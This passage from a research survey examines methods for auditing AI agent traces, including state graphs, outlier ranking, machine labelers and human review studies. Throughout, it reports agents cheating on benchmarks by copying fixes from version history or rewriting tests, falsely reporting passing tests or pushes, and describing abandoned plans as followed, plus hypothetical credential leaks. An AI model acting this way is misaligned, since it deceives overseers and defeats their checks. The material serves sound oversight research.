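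The savings are also modest in absolute terms, because the misconduct was fairly common. A reviewer reading actions in random order would have needed only 6 on Commit0 and 91 on ImpossibleBench to find a bad one. These counts also assume that the reviewer recognizes a bad action at first sight. A program decided when the search had succeeded, using fixed rules such as whether the command read the version history. A reviewer might overlook such a command, since Claude Opus 4.6 had called that kind routine. The first 20 actions on Hodoscope's list included an average of 5.6 bad ones on Commit0, but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on iQuest. On the last two testbeds, a reviewer who missed the first bad action might not see another for some time. The map helps because a dense red cluster is suspicious even when each action in it looks ordinary.

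### Why an outlier detector did worse than random reading

HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that *Divergent Paths* used to form states, can also search for outliers. Zhong and colleagues ran it on the comparison groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted the clusters. They used the correct answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each testbed, which gave HDBSCAN an unfair advantage. It beat random reading on Commit0 and ImpossibleBench, but on iQuest it needed 87 actions on average, compared with 29 for random reading.

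Zhong and colleagues explain that this ranking does not account for how close the target group's actions are to one another. Suppose a model takes 500 actions that no other model takes. If 400 are unrelated oddities and 100 are the same trick, an outlier detector can give all 500 similar scores, so the trick does not stand out. Hodoscope ranks the 100 first because they form a dense region.

This explains why HDBSCAN might be no better than random reading, but not why it was worse. For it to be worse, the bad actions must have fitted the other groups' clusters better than the average action did. That seems plausible, since programmers and agents often read a project's history for honest reasons, and iQuest's commands may have been similar to theirs.

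### What a comparison of groups can miss

Hodoscope loses its main signal if there is only one group, and much of its advantage if all groups misbehave equally, because the subtraction cancels out whatever they share. In Commit0, Claude Opus models also used the version history, according to the team's post, but MiniMax-M2.5 used it so much more that its cluster still stood out. If all 15 models had copied the code equally often, the map would have shown nothing unusual.

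Zhong and colleagues also warn that behavior found in only one or a few traces may not form a visible cluster. In their test with the fewest bad actions, 1.1% of actions were bad. In the worked example, if each of the 1,000 runs has 20 steps and each of the six runs in case A edits the test file once, those edits are 0.03% of all steps, a share nearly 40 times smaller than in that test.

Case C is a poor fit for a different reason. Hodoscope places individual actions on the map, so it can't show that the agent made a web request long after reading a file of credentials. Its summaries also omit file names, so reading the credentials might appear only as reading a file.

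### Comparing graphs arrow by arrow

A builder can also compare two groups by making a state graph for each and subtracting one graph's frequencies from the other's, much as Dorsch and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful runs. Process miners call this variant analysis. The survey *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) describes the first step as filtering an event log into groups of traces. Taymouri, La Rosa and Carmona (2019), in *Business Process Variant Analysis based on Mutual Fingerprints of Event Logs*, warn that testing every label and arrow separately can produce an unmanageable number of small differences. They instead compare whole traces and draw the distinguishing behavior as a directly-follows graph. On real logs, the two older methods they tested missed some differences between whole traces and reported some spurious ones.

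Rare behavior is also hard to detect with statistical tests. Suppose a builder compares 1,000 runs of a new model with 1,000 runs of an old one and finds an arrow that occurs in k runs, all by the new model. If both models were equally likely to take that path, each of the k runs would belong to the new model with probability ½, and the chance that all of them do would be about 1/2ᵏ. For the six runs in case A, assuming the graph has a label for editing test files, this chance is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

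That result could still be due to chance, because a graph with seven labels can have 49 arrows. Testing them all at the 5% level would produce two or three false discoveries on average even if the models behaved identically. A common correction divides 5% by 49, which lowers the threshold to about 0.1%. An arrow then has to occur in ten runs to pass.

Increasing the comparison to 10,000 runs of the old model would lower the chance to about 1/11ᵏ, so three runs would be enough for a significant result. Significance for the single run in case B would still require almost 1,000 times as many comparison runs as new ones. To find such a run, a reviewer has to read runs that look odd without waiting for a significant result.

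Broader categories make comparisons more manageable but can completely hide unusual runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) sorts each aspect of an agent's behavior into at most eight categories and compares how common they are under different conditions. Without a special tool for checking answers, prompts about verification raised the share of runs that checked against a reference only from 19% to 22%, and about three quarters checked only the format of the answer. This kind of comparison is useful for studying common habits, but the method adds any description that fits no cluster to the most similar one, so unusual behavior ends up in an ordinary category. *AgentHabit* (2026) has a language model read transcripts and propose ways to group them, and likewise tells the model to avoid distinctions that single out individual transcripts.

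### Deviance mining

If someone has already marked some runs as bad, a program can look for patterns that distinguish them from the rest. In process mining, this is called deviance mining. *Business Process Deviance Mining* (Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) compared several versions of it on six sets of traces from software, hospitals and an insurance company. In one hospital's set, a trace counted as deviant if the patient, who had chest pain, spent more than 180 minutes in the emergency department.

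The simplest method counts how often each activity occurs in a trace. Other methods look for sets or sequences of activities, including sequences with gaps. A classifier then learns which patterns predict deviance, and a decision tree can express the result as rules for an analyst. In one software log, a combination of three commands predicted failure, although none of the three did alone.

Such combinations helped most with software, where the traces were highly repetitive. The hospital and insurer processes varied more, and for them the combinations added little or nothing to simple activity counts. The best AUROC for these processes was only around 0.8. Language model agents are probably more like the hospitals and the insurer than the software, since most of the SWE-agent runs followed a path that no other run took.

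Sequences with gaps suit case C in principle, because "read credentials, then later send a web request" is such a sequence. But the study kept only patterns with a frequency of at least 25%, and the three leaking runs are 0.3% of the corpus. Deviant traces made up 44% to 71% of the study's datasets, so its results provide little evidence about rare misconduct. Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that frequent patterns tend to describe the larger class, and they duplicated deviant traces in some training sets to balance the classes. Duplicating the three leaking runs hundreds of times would raise the pattern above the threshold, along with every accidental feature those runs share.

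Details that the labels omit can matter more than the sequence. In *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns*, Bergami, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2021) added recorded data, such as a patient's diagnosis or the amount of a payment. In tests where they defined deviance by such data, a rule learner using only activity counts found 21% of the deviant traces, and 34% of the traces it flagged were deviant. With the data, these figures rose to 78% and 83%. Defining deviance this way favored the data, but an agent's misconduct can also depend on such details, as it does on the web address in case C.

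### Samples that leave out rare runs

Process miners often sample a log to save computing time, and most want a typical sample. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (van der Werf, Polyvyanyy and colleagues, 2020) describes a stratified method that groups identical sequences of labels and takes the same share of each group. It rounds each share to the nearest whole number of traces, and rounds halves to the nearest even number. In a 10% sample, a sequence that occurs five times should contribute half a trace, which rounds to zero. Even a 50% sample leaves out every sequence that occurs only once, including the one in case B. An extended version fills the remaining places but starts with the most frequent sequences that are still missing.

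*Performance-Preserving Event Log Sampling for Predictive Monitoring* (2023) offers reviewers a better method, which keeps at least one trace of every distinct sequence. This reduces the paper's example from ten traces to four and would always keep case B. But it removes few traces when runs vary a lot, and would still leave 1,730 of the 2,000 SWE-agent traces. It can also miss the dishonest run in case A if an honest run has the same sequence of labels. One version of the method favors traces with the most typical details, which would tend to select the honest run.

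A graph that fits its sample well doesn't show that the sample represents the full log. In a log of 150,370 traffic fines, van der Werf and colleagues found that samples with fewer of the log's distinct arrows tended to produce models with better fitness. They measured fitness against the sample itself, and a sample with few odd traces is probably easier to fit.

### Using a graph to choose which runs to read

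A reviewer can use a state graph to do the opposite and read more runs from its unusual parts. In case A, 6 of the 1,000 runs rewrite the test file. The chance that a random sample of 50 runs includes at least one of them is

1 − C(994, 50) / C(1000, 50) ≈ 27%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Now suppose the graph has a separate state for editing test files, which 60 runs visit, including all six bad ones. Reading 20 of those 60 runs finds a bad one with probability

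1 − C(54, 20) / C(60, 20) ≈ 92%.

Random reading would take about 350 runs to reach the same probability. The benefit depends on how many ordinary runs share the state.

| Runs that visit the state | Chance that 20 of them include a bad run |
|---|---|
| 60 | 92% |
| 206 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 11% |

The last row describes the original six labels. Every run visits "edit", so choosing runs from that state is no better than choosing them at random.

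These figures assume that the reviewer already suspects the right state. A reviewer who doesn't know which state to suspect could read seven runs from each of the seven states, 49 in total. The seven from the test-editing state would have a 54% chance of including a bad run, twice the chance from 50 random runs. This works as long as the graph separates test edits from other edits.

For case B, the reviewer can read one run for each arrow in the original graph. The graph has at most 36 arrows, so 36 runs are enough to include the run that deletes a directory right after reading it, unless its arrow has been filtered out. A random sample of 36 runs has only a 3.6% chance of including it. In case C, the reviewer has no reason to pick the leaking runs based on the original graph, and a random sample of 50 runs has a 14% chance of including one.

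## Whether machine-written labels match what the agent did

Reading 20 runs from the "edit a test file" state is useful only if the agent edited a test file in those runs. A rule that matches file names can more or less guarantee this. But many people who build these graphs have a language model write the labels, and some rely on what the agent reported about its own work. A graph built this way can be wrong because the agent misreported what it did, the labeling model misread what the agent did, or the analyst chose labels that produce the graph they expected.

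### What agents leave out of their own accounts

When a coding agent finishes, it usually writes a short message about what it did, and many developers read little else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares these messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The software logs each tool call automatically, so the agent can't embellish the record.

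A language model split each final message into separate claims. Simple rules then matched the claims to actions in the log, with the model used where the rules failed. On average, the claims referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims. In another test, a model had to list the types of action in the session, such as reading, writing and running commands, from the final message alone. Its F1 score against the log averaged 0.20. Messages left out only slightly more when the developer later had to correct the agent's code, so a sparse message was a poor warning sign.

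False claims are a bigger problem for oversight than omissions. One agent wrote "All tests pass", but its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log had no push command. A graph built from these messages would show a "test" state in the first run, even though the agent never ran a test.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether the final message drifts toward the agent's original plan. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the message R to sequences of action types. LCS(R, P) is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both R and P in the same order, with gaps allowed. Their index is

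LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|,

which is positive when the message resembles the plan more than the log. The median was zero, but the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55). They conclude that agents who abandon a plan tend to describe their work as if they had followed it.

However, part of this pattern follows from the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. Anything the message shares with the plan is then also in the log, so the index can't be positive. It can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, which makes some correlation likely even if agents describe their work without bias.

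### A graph drawn from the agent's reports

*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that depends on such self-reports. An agent doing scientific research reports each subtask when it finishes. A second model, the monitor, turns the report into a node and decides which earlier nodes the subtask depended on. A program then rejects any node whose parent doesn't exist and any arrow that would create a cycle.

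Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology tried the system on seven research tasks. They judged 101 of 103 nodes (98%) and 120 of 125 arrows (96%) to be correct. They rated its usability at 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for working from the raw dialogue, logs and code.

These accuracy figures cover only what the monitor drew, so they don't drop when the agent doesn't report a step or the monitor leaves out an arrow. Gao, Li and colleagues list missing arrows among the system's failures. In one task, the monitor didn't connect all the experiments to the final summary. When an agent started a new line of work late in a long run, the monitor sometimes attached it to the end of the previous line, so independent experiments looked like consecutive steps.

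The system also tells the agent not to report debugging or exploratory work. This keeps the graph tidy, but an agent could try twenty analyses, report only the most flattering one and still get a graph in which every node is correct. An overseer who worries about selective reporting needs a graph built from the log.

### When the labeling model misreads the log

Working from the log doesn't help if the labeler misunderstands it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this problem when they checked their own matching model. They judged by hand whether the log supported each of 99 claims, without seeing the model's classifications.

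| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%, but some of this agreement is luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The hand coding accepted 36% of the claims and the model accepted 67%, so p_e = 0.36 × 0.67 + 0.64 × 0.33, or about 0.45. This gives κ = 0.185, which is very low.

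The errors also mostly favored the agent. The model accepted 37 claims that the log didn't support and rejected only 7 that the log supported. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from its judgments of whether claims were true. The finding about omissions is more reliable, because a lenient matcher undercounts what the messages leave out.

How well labelers agree depends heavily on how specific the labels are. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a vocabulary for agent traces with 10 broad actions, such as planning and executing, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories. They measured how often people and models chose the same label for the same passage.

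| Level of detail | Two people | A person and a model | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76–0.84 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71–0.76 |
| 120 categories | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65–0.68 |

*Agreement as kappa. Ranges cover different models or different sets of traces.*

The columns come from different samples, and the middle one covers only 36 passages. Still, the last row gives reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that labels are right. The models agreed fairly well with one another on the finest categories, but people agreed with neither the models nor each other. The models may share tendencies that people don't, or the categories may be too vague to have a right answer. Labels for observable acts, such as "edited a test file", should be much easier to apply consistently than labels for thought processes, such as "recognized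 a knowledge boundary".

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used GPT-OSS-120B to apply the ten broad labels to 947,383 steps from 27,803 runs. They then calculated how often each kind of action followed another, which is the same information as the arrows in a state graph. They compared the model's labels with one person's on 56 steps, and the overall kappa was only 0.30. The person labeled 13 of these steps as memory operations and the model labeled none that way, so a graph of these steps built from the model's labels would have no "memory" node.

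The task was harder than in the table because the model also had to find the relevant passages. Zhao and colleagues kept only features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. These tests remove random noise, but a labeler that always makes the same mistake can pass all three.

Narrower questions seem to help automated judges agree with people. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge that checked one subgoal at a time using grading notes had a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 with human raters, though the study counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figure. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), an automated judge's kappa with the majority verdict of four experts ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 on four questions. On one of those questions, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.40, so no labeler could have matched them all.

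Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare events. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), one judge checked whether a simulated user had behaved correctly. It agreed with a person on 77 of 100 runs, but its kappa was 0.14. The person had passed 90 of the runs, so a program that passed every run would have agreed on 90.

Even a low error rate can give a rare arrow more false occurrences than real ones. Suppose that in the corpus of 1,000 coding runs, 5,000 steps come straight after a read, and the labeler wrongly writes "delete" for 1 in 1,000 of them. The arrow from "read" to "delete" then has about five false occurrences as well as the real one in case B. A reviewer can find the real one by opening all six, if each label links back to its step.

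### When the choice of labels shapes the result

Poorly chosen definitions can give a misleading picture even when the labeler applies them correctly. Pilditch and colleagues warn that an analyst has many defensible options for which model to use, which categories to define and how much text gets one label, and that a series of such choices can lead to a finding nobody else can reproduce. Their main example, the 13-million-token run in which an agent wrote a machine learning paper, illustrates both this danger and the benefits of their tool.

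Transect, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, numbers the main agent's outputs, of which there were 580 in this run. It uses those numbers as a shared timeline for the agent's activities, its token use, the launch of sub-agents, messages from the human operator and the points where the software condensed the agent's context. Ordinary code extracts the recorded facts, while language models label the activities. A reviewer can trace any label back to the turns it is based on.

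For this run, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times, choosing from ten research labels or "other", and the most common label was kept. The timeline begins with a long stretch of sorting out permissions and tools. The agent then alternates between building and testing, and finally between writing and reviewing. By a count that includes some of the text the models read, self-review and writing used 10.7 million of 14.5 million tokens, while devising a solution used about 22,000. Only 2 of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", compared with 56 labelled "reflecting".

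This fits an earlier assessment of the same series of runs, which found that the agents wrote thorough papers with few new ideas. But each output could have only one label, so if the agent thought of a hypothesis while debugging, the output may count only as debugging. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that this rule could have produced part of the expected result. Allowing several labels per output would test this directly.

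The figures for sub-agents have a similar weakness. By default, Transect labels a sub-agent by its instructions, so a sub-agent that was asked to survey the literature but spent its time debugging is still labeled as surveying the literature. The activity totals also assign a sub-agent's tokens to whatever the main agent was doing when it launched the sub-agent, which matters a lot when sub-agents produced most of the text.

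All five labels matched for 474 of the 580 outputs, or 82%. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but the same model wrote all five and also powered the agent. Pilditch and colleagues stress that repeatability doesn't establish accuracy, which would require comparing the labels with independent labels from experts.

Transect recommends fixing the categories before analyzing the runs to be compared, and testing them on runs that weren't used to develop them. Its built-in labelers always offer "none of the above", so the model doesn't have to force an odd step into an ordinary category. Transect can also replace the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions. If many labels then change, the model may have been responding to a name like "hypothesising" instead of its definition.

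The analyst's choices can greatly affect the results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared final messages with plans and logs using two formulas. The message was closer to the plan than to the log in 73.1% of sessions under the first formula and 38.7% under the second. They published both figures but relied on the second formula, because the first favors shorter texts and the plan is shorter than the log.

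### Inspect Scout and Docent

Transect builds on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analyzing traces. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents it as a way to learn why agents fail as well as how often. Scout's basic unit is the scanner, a program that either extracts recorded facts from a trace or asks a language model about them. Scout stores the answers so others can inspect them later without rerunning the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also built transcript analysis tools, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using them to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests.

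Docent, from the research organization Transluce, is also designed to make machine analysis easier to check. Users can ask a coding agent to investigate a set of traces, but the agent may misread the data or cherry-pick examples, and users can't tell this from its final answer. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a remedy in which the agent first writes its method as a series of steps. Query steps select and group runs. Reading steps give a language model the selected runs, a fixed question and a required format for the answer. A person can review the plan before any reading starts, and the model cites particular passages in the trace to support its claims.

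In a demonstration on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent software changes, GPT-5.5 read 200 successful runs selected by the plan and scored each from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating. Transluce found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. The plan leaves out failed runs, so it can't detect an agent that tried to cheat and failed. Anyone who reads the plan can see this gap. Users can also have steps approved automatically, which saves time but removes this check.

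Links to the evidence make false alarms easy to catch. They help much less when the labeler misses something, because a reviewer has no label to click on. To find omissions, someone has to read a sample of the steps the labeler did not flag.

### Letting the categories come from the traces

All these tools need someone to supply a question or a list of categories. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a method that social scientists use when they don't yet have categories. In grounded theory, researchers label what they find in interviews or documents, group the labels, and revise the groups as they read more. They stop at *saturation*, when new material no longer adds anything important.

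AutoTraceGT processes runs in batches of 30. One model gives episodes in each run a short label and records their location and a verbatim quote. Another groups the labels into categories. A third compares these with the existing list and by default merges a new category into an old one if they are compatible. The process stops when additions make up less than 20% of the changes to the list for two batches in a row, so a few new categories may still be appearing. A final model writes an overall account of the behavior.

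Lu and colleagues compared the results with experts' lists of failure types for three benchmarks. AutoTraceGT covered between 74% and 91% of the experts' types. The same model covered only 55% to 64% when given as many runs as would fit in a single prompt. Another model judged the matches, and two people who checked 100 of its decisions mostly agreed (κ = 0.66 and 0.76).

AutoTraceGT also found 17 categories that matched nothing on the experts' lists, and both annotators considered all of them valid. In one category, the agent announces a new plan and then continues as before. A labeler would miss this if it read only the agent's words or only its actions.

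Saturation is a poor guide to rare misconduct, however. In the three cases for which Lu and colleagues give full costs, AutoTraceGT stopped after three to six batches, or 90 to 180 runs. Behavior that occurs in 1 run in 1,000 has only a 9% to 16% chance of appearing in that many runs. If it does appear, AutoTraceGT may merge it into a common category, since the method favors merging. The method is better suited to naming frequent problems, and a full list of categories costs only $0.74 to $1.91.

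### If a model can read every trace

A language model could instead read every run in full, without a graph. The full text includes details that the labels leave out, such as which file the agent edited, what the deleted directory held and where the web request went. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. In the study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5 marked up a trace for three to four cents and GPT-5-mini for less than one cent, although these traces were fairly short. At those prices, reading the corpus of 1,000 runs would cost about $5 to $40.

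Models also seem to judge an agent's steps better when they see the whole run. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, compared a judge that saw the whole run with one that assessed each step separately. The whole-run judge agreed substantially with people, while the step-by-step judge agreed less (κ between 0.51 and 0.61), mainly because it was too lenient. A model that labels isolated steps for a graph may have the same problem.

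Lu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing whether four models could predict a run's failure from its first half. In one version, the model saw a few examples, then read the text and predicted the outcome itself. In the other, the model marked which of AutoTraceGT's categories were present and which occurred together, and a trained classifier used those marks to predict the outcome.

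| Model | Customer service | Web browsing | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.516 → 0.612 | 0.620 → 0.706 | 0.720 → 0.765 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.531 → 0.624 | 0.635 → 0.751 | 0.702 → 0.770 |
| GPT-5 | 0.550 → 0.596 | 0.679 → 0.807 | 0.804 → 0.769 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.516 → 0.615 | 0.609 → 0.755 | 0.713 → 0.704 |

*AUROC for direct reading → categories with a classifier.*

The categories did better than direct reading in 10 of the 12 comparisons. However, the classifier learned from many runs with known outcomes, while the direct reader saw only a few examples, so the advantage may come from the training. GPT-5 did better on coding when it read the text directly, and newer models may well do so on the other tasks too. The categories also contained no information about order, so the results aren't evidence that a graph's arrows are useful.

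The best argument for a graph is that a model reading one run at a time has no information about what is normal for the corpus. In case B, deleting a directory after reading it may look reasonable, and only a comparison with the other 999 runs shows that it is unique. A model reading runs can also miss misconduct that nobody has described to it, as Claude Opus 4.6 missed the search through a project's version history. Someone also still has to count and compare the model's 1,000 verdicts, and a graph is a natural format for that.

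If the same language model labels the steps in a graph and judges the runs, it can make the same mistake twice, and the graph then offers little independent confirmation. A graph made by applying fixed rules to the log is a better complement because its errors are different. It misses whatever the rules leave out, but an agent's good excuse for a command doesn't affect whether the command is recorded. A reviewer could have a model read all 1,000 runs, then personally open any run that the model cleared but that contains a rare arrow, which would include the one in case B.

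## What human reviewers find with graphs and without them

A rare arrow in the graph can lead a reviewer to the one run in case B where the agent deletes a directory right after reading it. The reviewer still has to open that run and recognize that something is wrong. Experiments have had mixed results on whether graphs help reviewers do this. In one, people who saw an agent's work as a flowchart missed most of its wrong answers. In two others, people did far better with a graph than with a log.

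### Judging an answer from a flowchart

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and runs code for a user. Its normal display lists every step, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. A graph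 built from that log would have repeated the error.

Participants found the normal display long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter ones. One was a flowchart with a node for each important action and arrows showing their order. Another, the citation display, explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each checked or unchecked, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. Participants then judged finished runs, with two wrong answers and one right answer for each display.

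| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 390 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

*Counts follow from the published percentages. For some questions, "insufficient information" also counted as correct.*

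Participants did best with the list of requirements on both kinds of answer, so the list didn't just make them more suspicious. When participants trusted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart can show that an agent went to a suitable website, searched it and read a page, but not that it misread the page. One participant thought the flowchart would expose an error only if a whole step rested on a wrong assumption.

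People also had trouble when they weren't shown the agent's process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the list of requirements, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citations. Some said the list felt disconnected from what the agent had done.

The comparison is rough because each display came with its own questions, so the flowchart may have had harder ones, and the gap between the best and worst displays is only six judgments. The researchers also made the displays by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list showed a check mark for it.

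More importantly, each flowchart showed a single run, so participants couldn't see whether a step was unusual, which is the main thing a graph of many runs adds. The study is good evidence that a plausible sequence of steps can mislead people, but it doesn't test a graph built from many runs.

### More confident, but no better at catching errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the normal display and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the normal display. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of displays and questions across participants.

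| | Normal display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when recognizing a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

*Counts follow from the published percentages and averages.*

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgments out of 48. Both came from right answers that participants no longer rejected. They caught as many errors as before, and when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right.

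The rise in misplaced confidence is the only difference here whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and it barely does. The time savings could be chance. The researchers suspect that the rows of green check marks contributed to the misplaced confidence. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

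The extra confidence weakens oversight even if accuracy stays the same, because a reviewer who feels sure about accepting a run probably won't ask a colleague to look at it, as one with doubts might.

### Finding a pattern that someone has described

Jyu and colleagues got a much better result with Graphectory Viewer, which draws each coding run as a graph colored by phase. Five people searched sets of 25 traces for one that matched each of five descriptions, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a tool result longer than 20,000 characters. With a command-line viewer, they gave 2 correct answers out of 25, and nobody finished within the ten-minute limit. With the graphs, they gave 21 correct answers, and three people finished in under eight minutes.

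Practice probably doesn't explain a difference this large, even though everyone used the command-line viewer first. The choice of tasks matters more. One task was to find a thought longer than 700 characters, and the graph viewer sizes its arrowheads by the length of the thought. A short program could also have found the long texts and repeated commands without any display. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may favor visual search and that they used a small convenience sample.

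*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of VibeTrace, a display for coding agents. VibeTrace draws each stage of a run as a chain of icons, with bigger icons for longer actions and red ones for failed actions. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real traces. Each person saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five as ordinary logs, and a second version of the questionnaire swapped the formats.

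Accuracy rose from 76% with the logs to 95% with VibeTrace, and the average time per question fell from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds. Because the researchers swapped the formats, harder questions in one format can't explain these differences. This makes the result the strongest evidence among these studies that drawing a run can help people understand it.

But the questions asked what the agent was doing, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. A reader asked what caused an error already knows there is one, and multiple-choice options narrow the search further. The red icons also help. In a separate trial, a user spotted three of them in a long run and worked out that the agent had lacked permission to write files. Misconduct often triggers no red icon, because every command succeeds when an agent rewrites a test or copies a fix from a project's version history.

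### What favorable ratings can establish

Other studies asked people for their opinion of a display without checking their answers. In *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), five computer science researchers tried a tool that draws an agent's thoughts, actions and results as separate nodes. A person labels the connections between them, for instance as "repetition" or "misinterpretation". All five gave the tool 4 or 5 out of 5 when rating whether it was more efficient than raw logs. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 5 on whether they could interpret the graph without guessing. Some wanted short summaries in the nodes instead of codes such as "T0". The study had no comparison group, and Sajadi and colleagues present it as design feedback.

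*Atlas* (Suh et al., 2026) compared two displays of long research runs. (The system is unrelated to the ATLAS tool for security agents.) Atlas draws a run as a tree whose branches are the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. Fourteen researchers each submitted two research goals, and an agent worked on each goal for an average of 84 minutes. A run produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Each researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a chat window with a file viewer.

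Both displays gave access to the full transcript, but participants had trouble finding the rejected directions in the chat. Their median rating for understanding the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 with the chat to 6.0 with the tree, and median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a scale of 0 to 20. On harder questions, such as whether the findings addressed the research goal, some participants found the two displays about equally useful.

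Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. One had understood from the agent's summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to obtain the intended dataset. The tree helped catch a real error, but this is a single anecdote. Suh and colleagues state that their ratings don't establish that verification was more accurate. The Magentic-UI results give reason to take that warning seriously, because participants there became more confident without catching more errors.

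### Opening the right run and recognizing the problem

These results conflict less than they seem to. To find a bad run in a corpus, a reviewer has to open it and then recognize what is wrong:

P(find) = P(open) × P(recognize once open).

Jyu and colleagues mainly tested the first factor. Their participants had to find a trace among 25, using descriptions so exact that recognizing the right one took little judgment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested only the second factor, because every participant already had the run open and had to decide whether anything was wrong with it. Yan and colleagues also gave participants the relevant excerpt, but told them in the questions what to look for.

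The two factors can move in opposite directions. Suppose a reviewer has one hour for the corpus of 1,000 coding runs and needs two minutes per run. The reviewer can read 30 runs, which, if chosen at random, gives a 3% chance of opening the one in case B. If the reviewer would recognize the problem half the time, the chance of finding it is 1.5%.

Now suppose a graph marks rare arrows, which raises the chance of opening the run to 90%, but its orderly appearance reassures the reviewer, so the chance of recognizing the problem falls from 50% to 39%. The reviewer now finds the bad run 35% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a graph can make people worse at judging a run and still much better at finding a bad one.

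Reviewers lose this benefit if the graph gives them no reason to open the right run. With the original six labels, for example, the graph doesn't make reviewers more likely to open the runs in case A, but it may still make those runs look normal. Reviewers also lose the benefit if they judge a run from the graph alone.

### Missing a defect in plain view

People often miss a problem even when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write six short Python programs with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a "silent" defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

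Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Defects that participants noticed but failed to repair also counted as misses, so they may have recognized somewhat more than 39%. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

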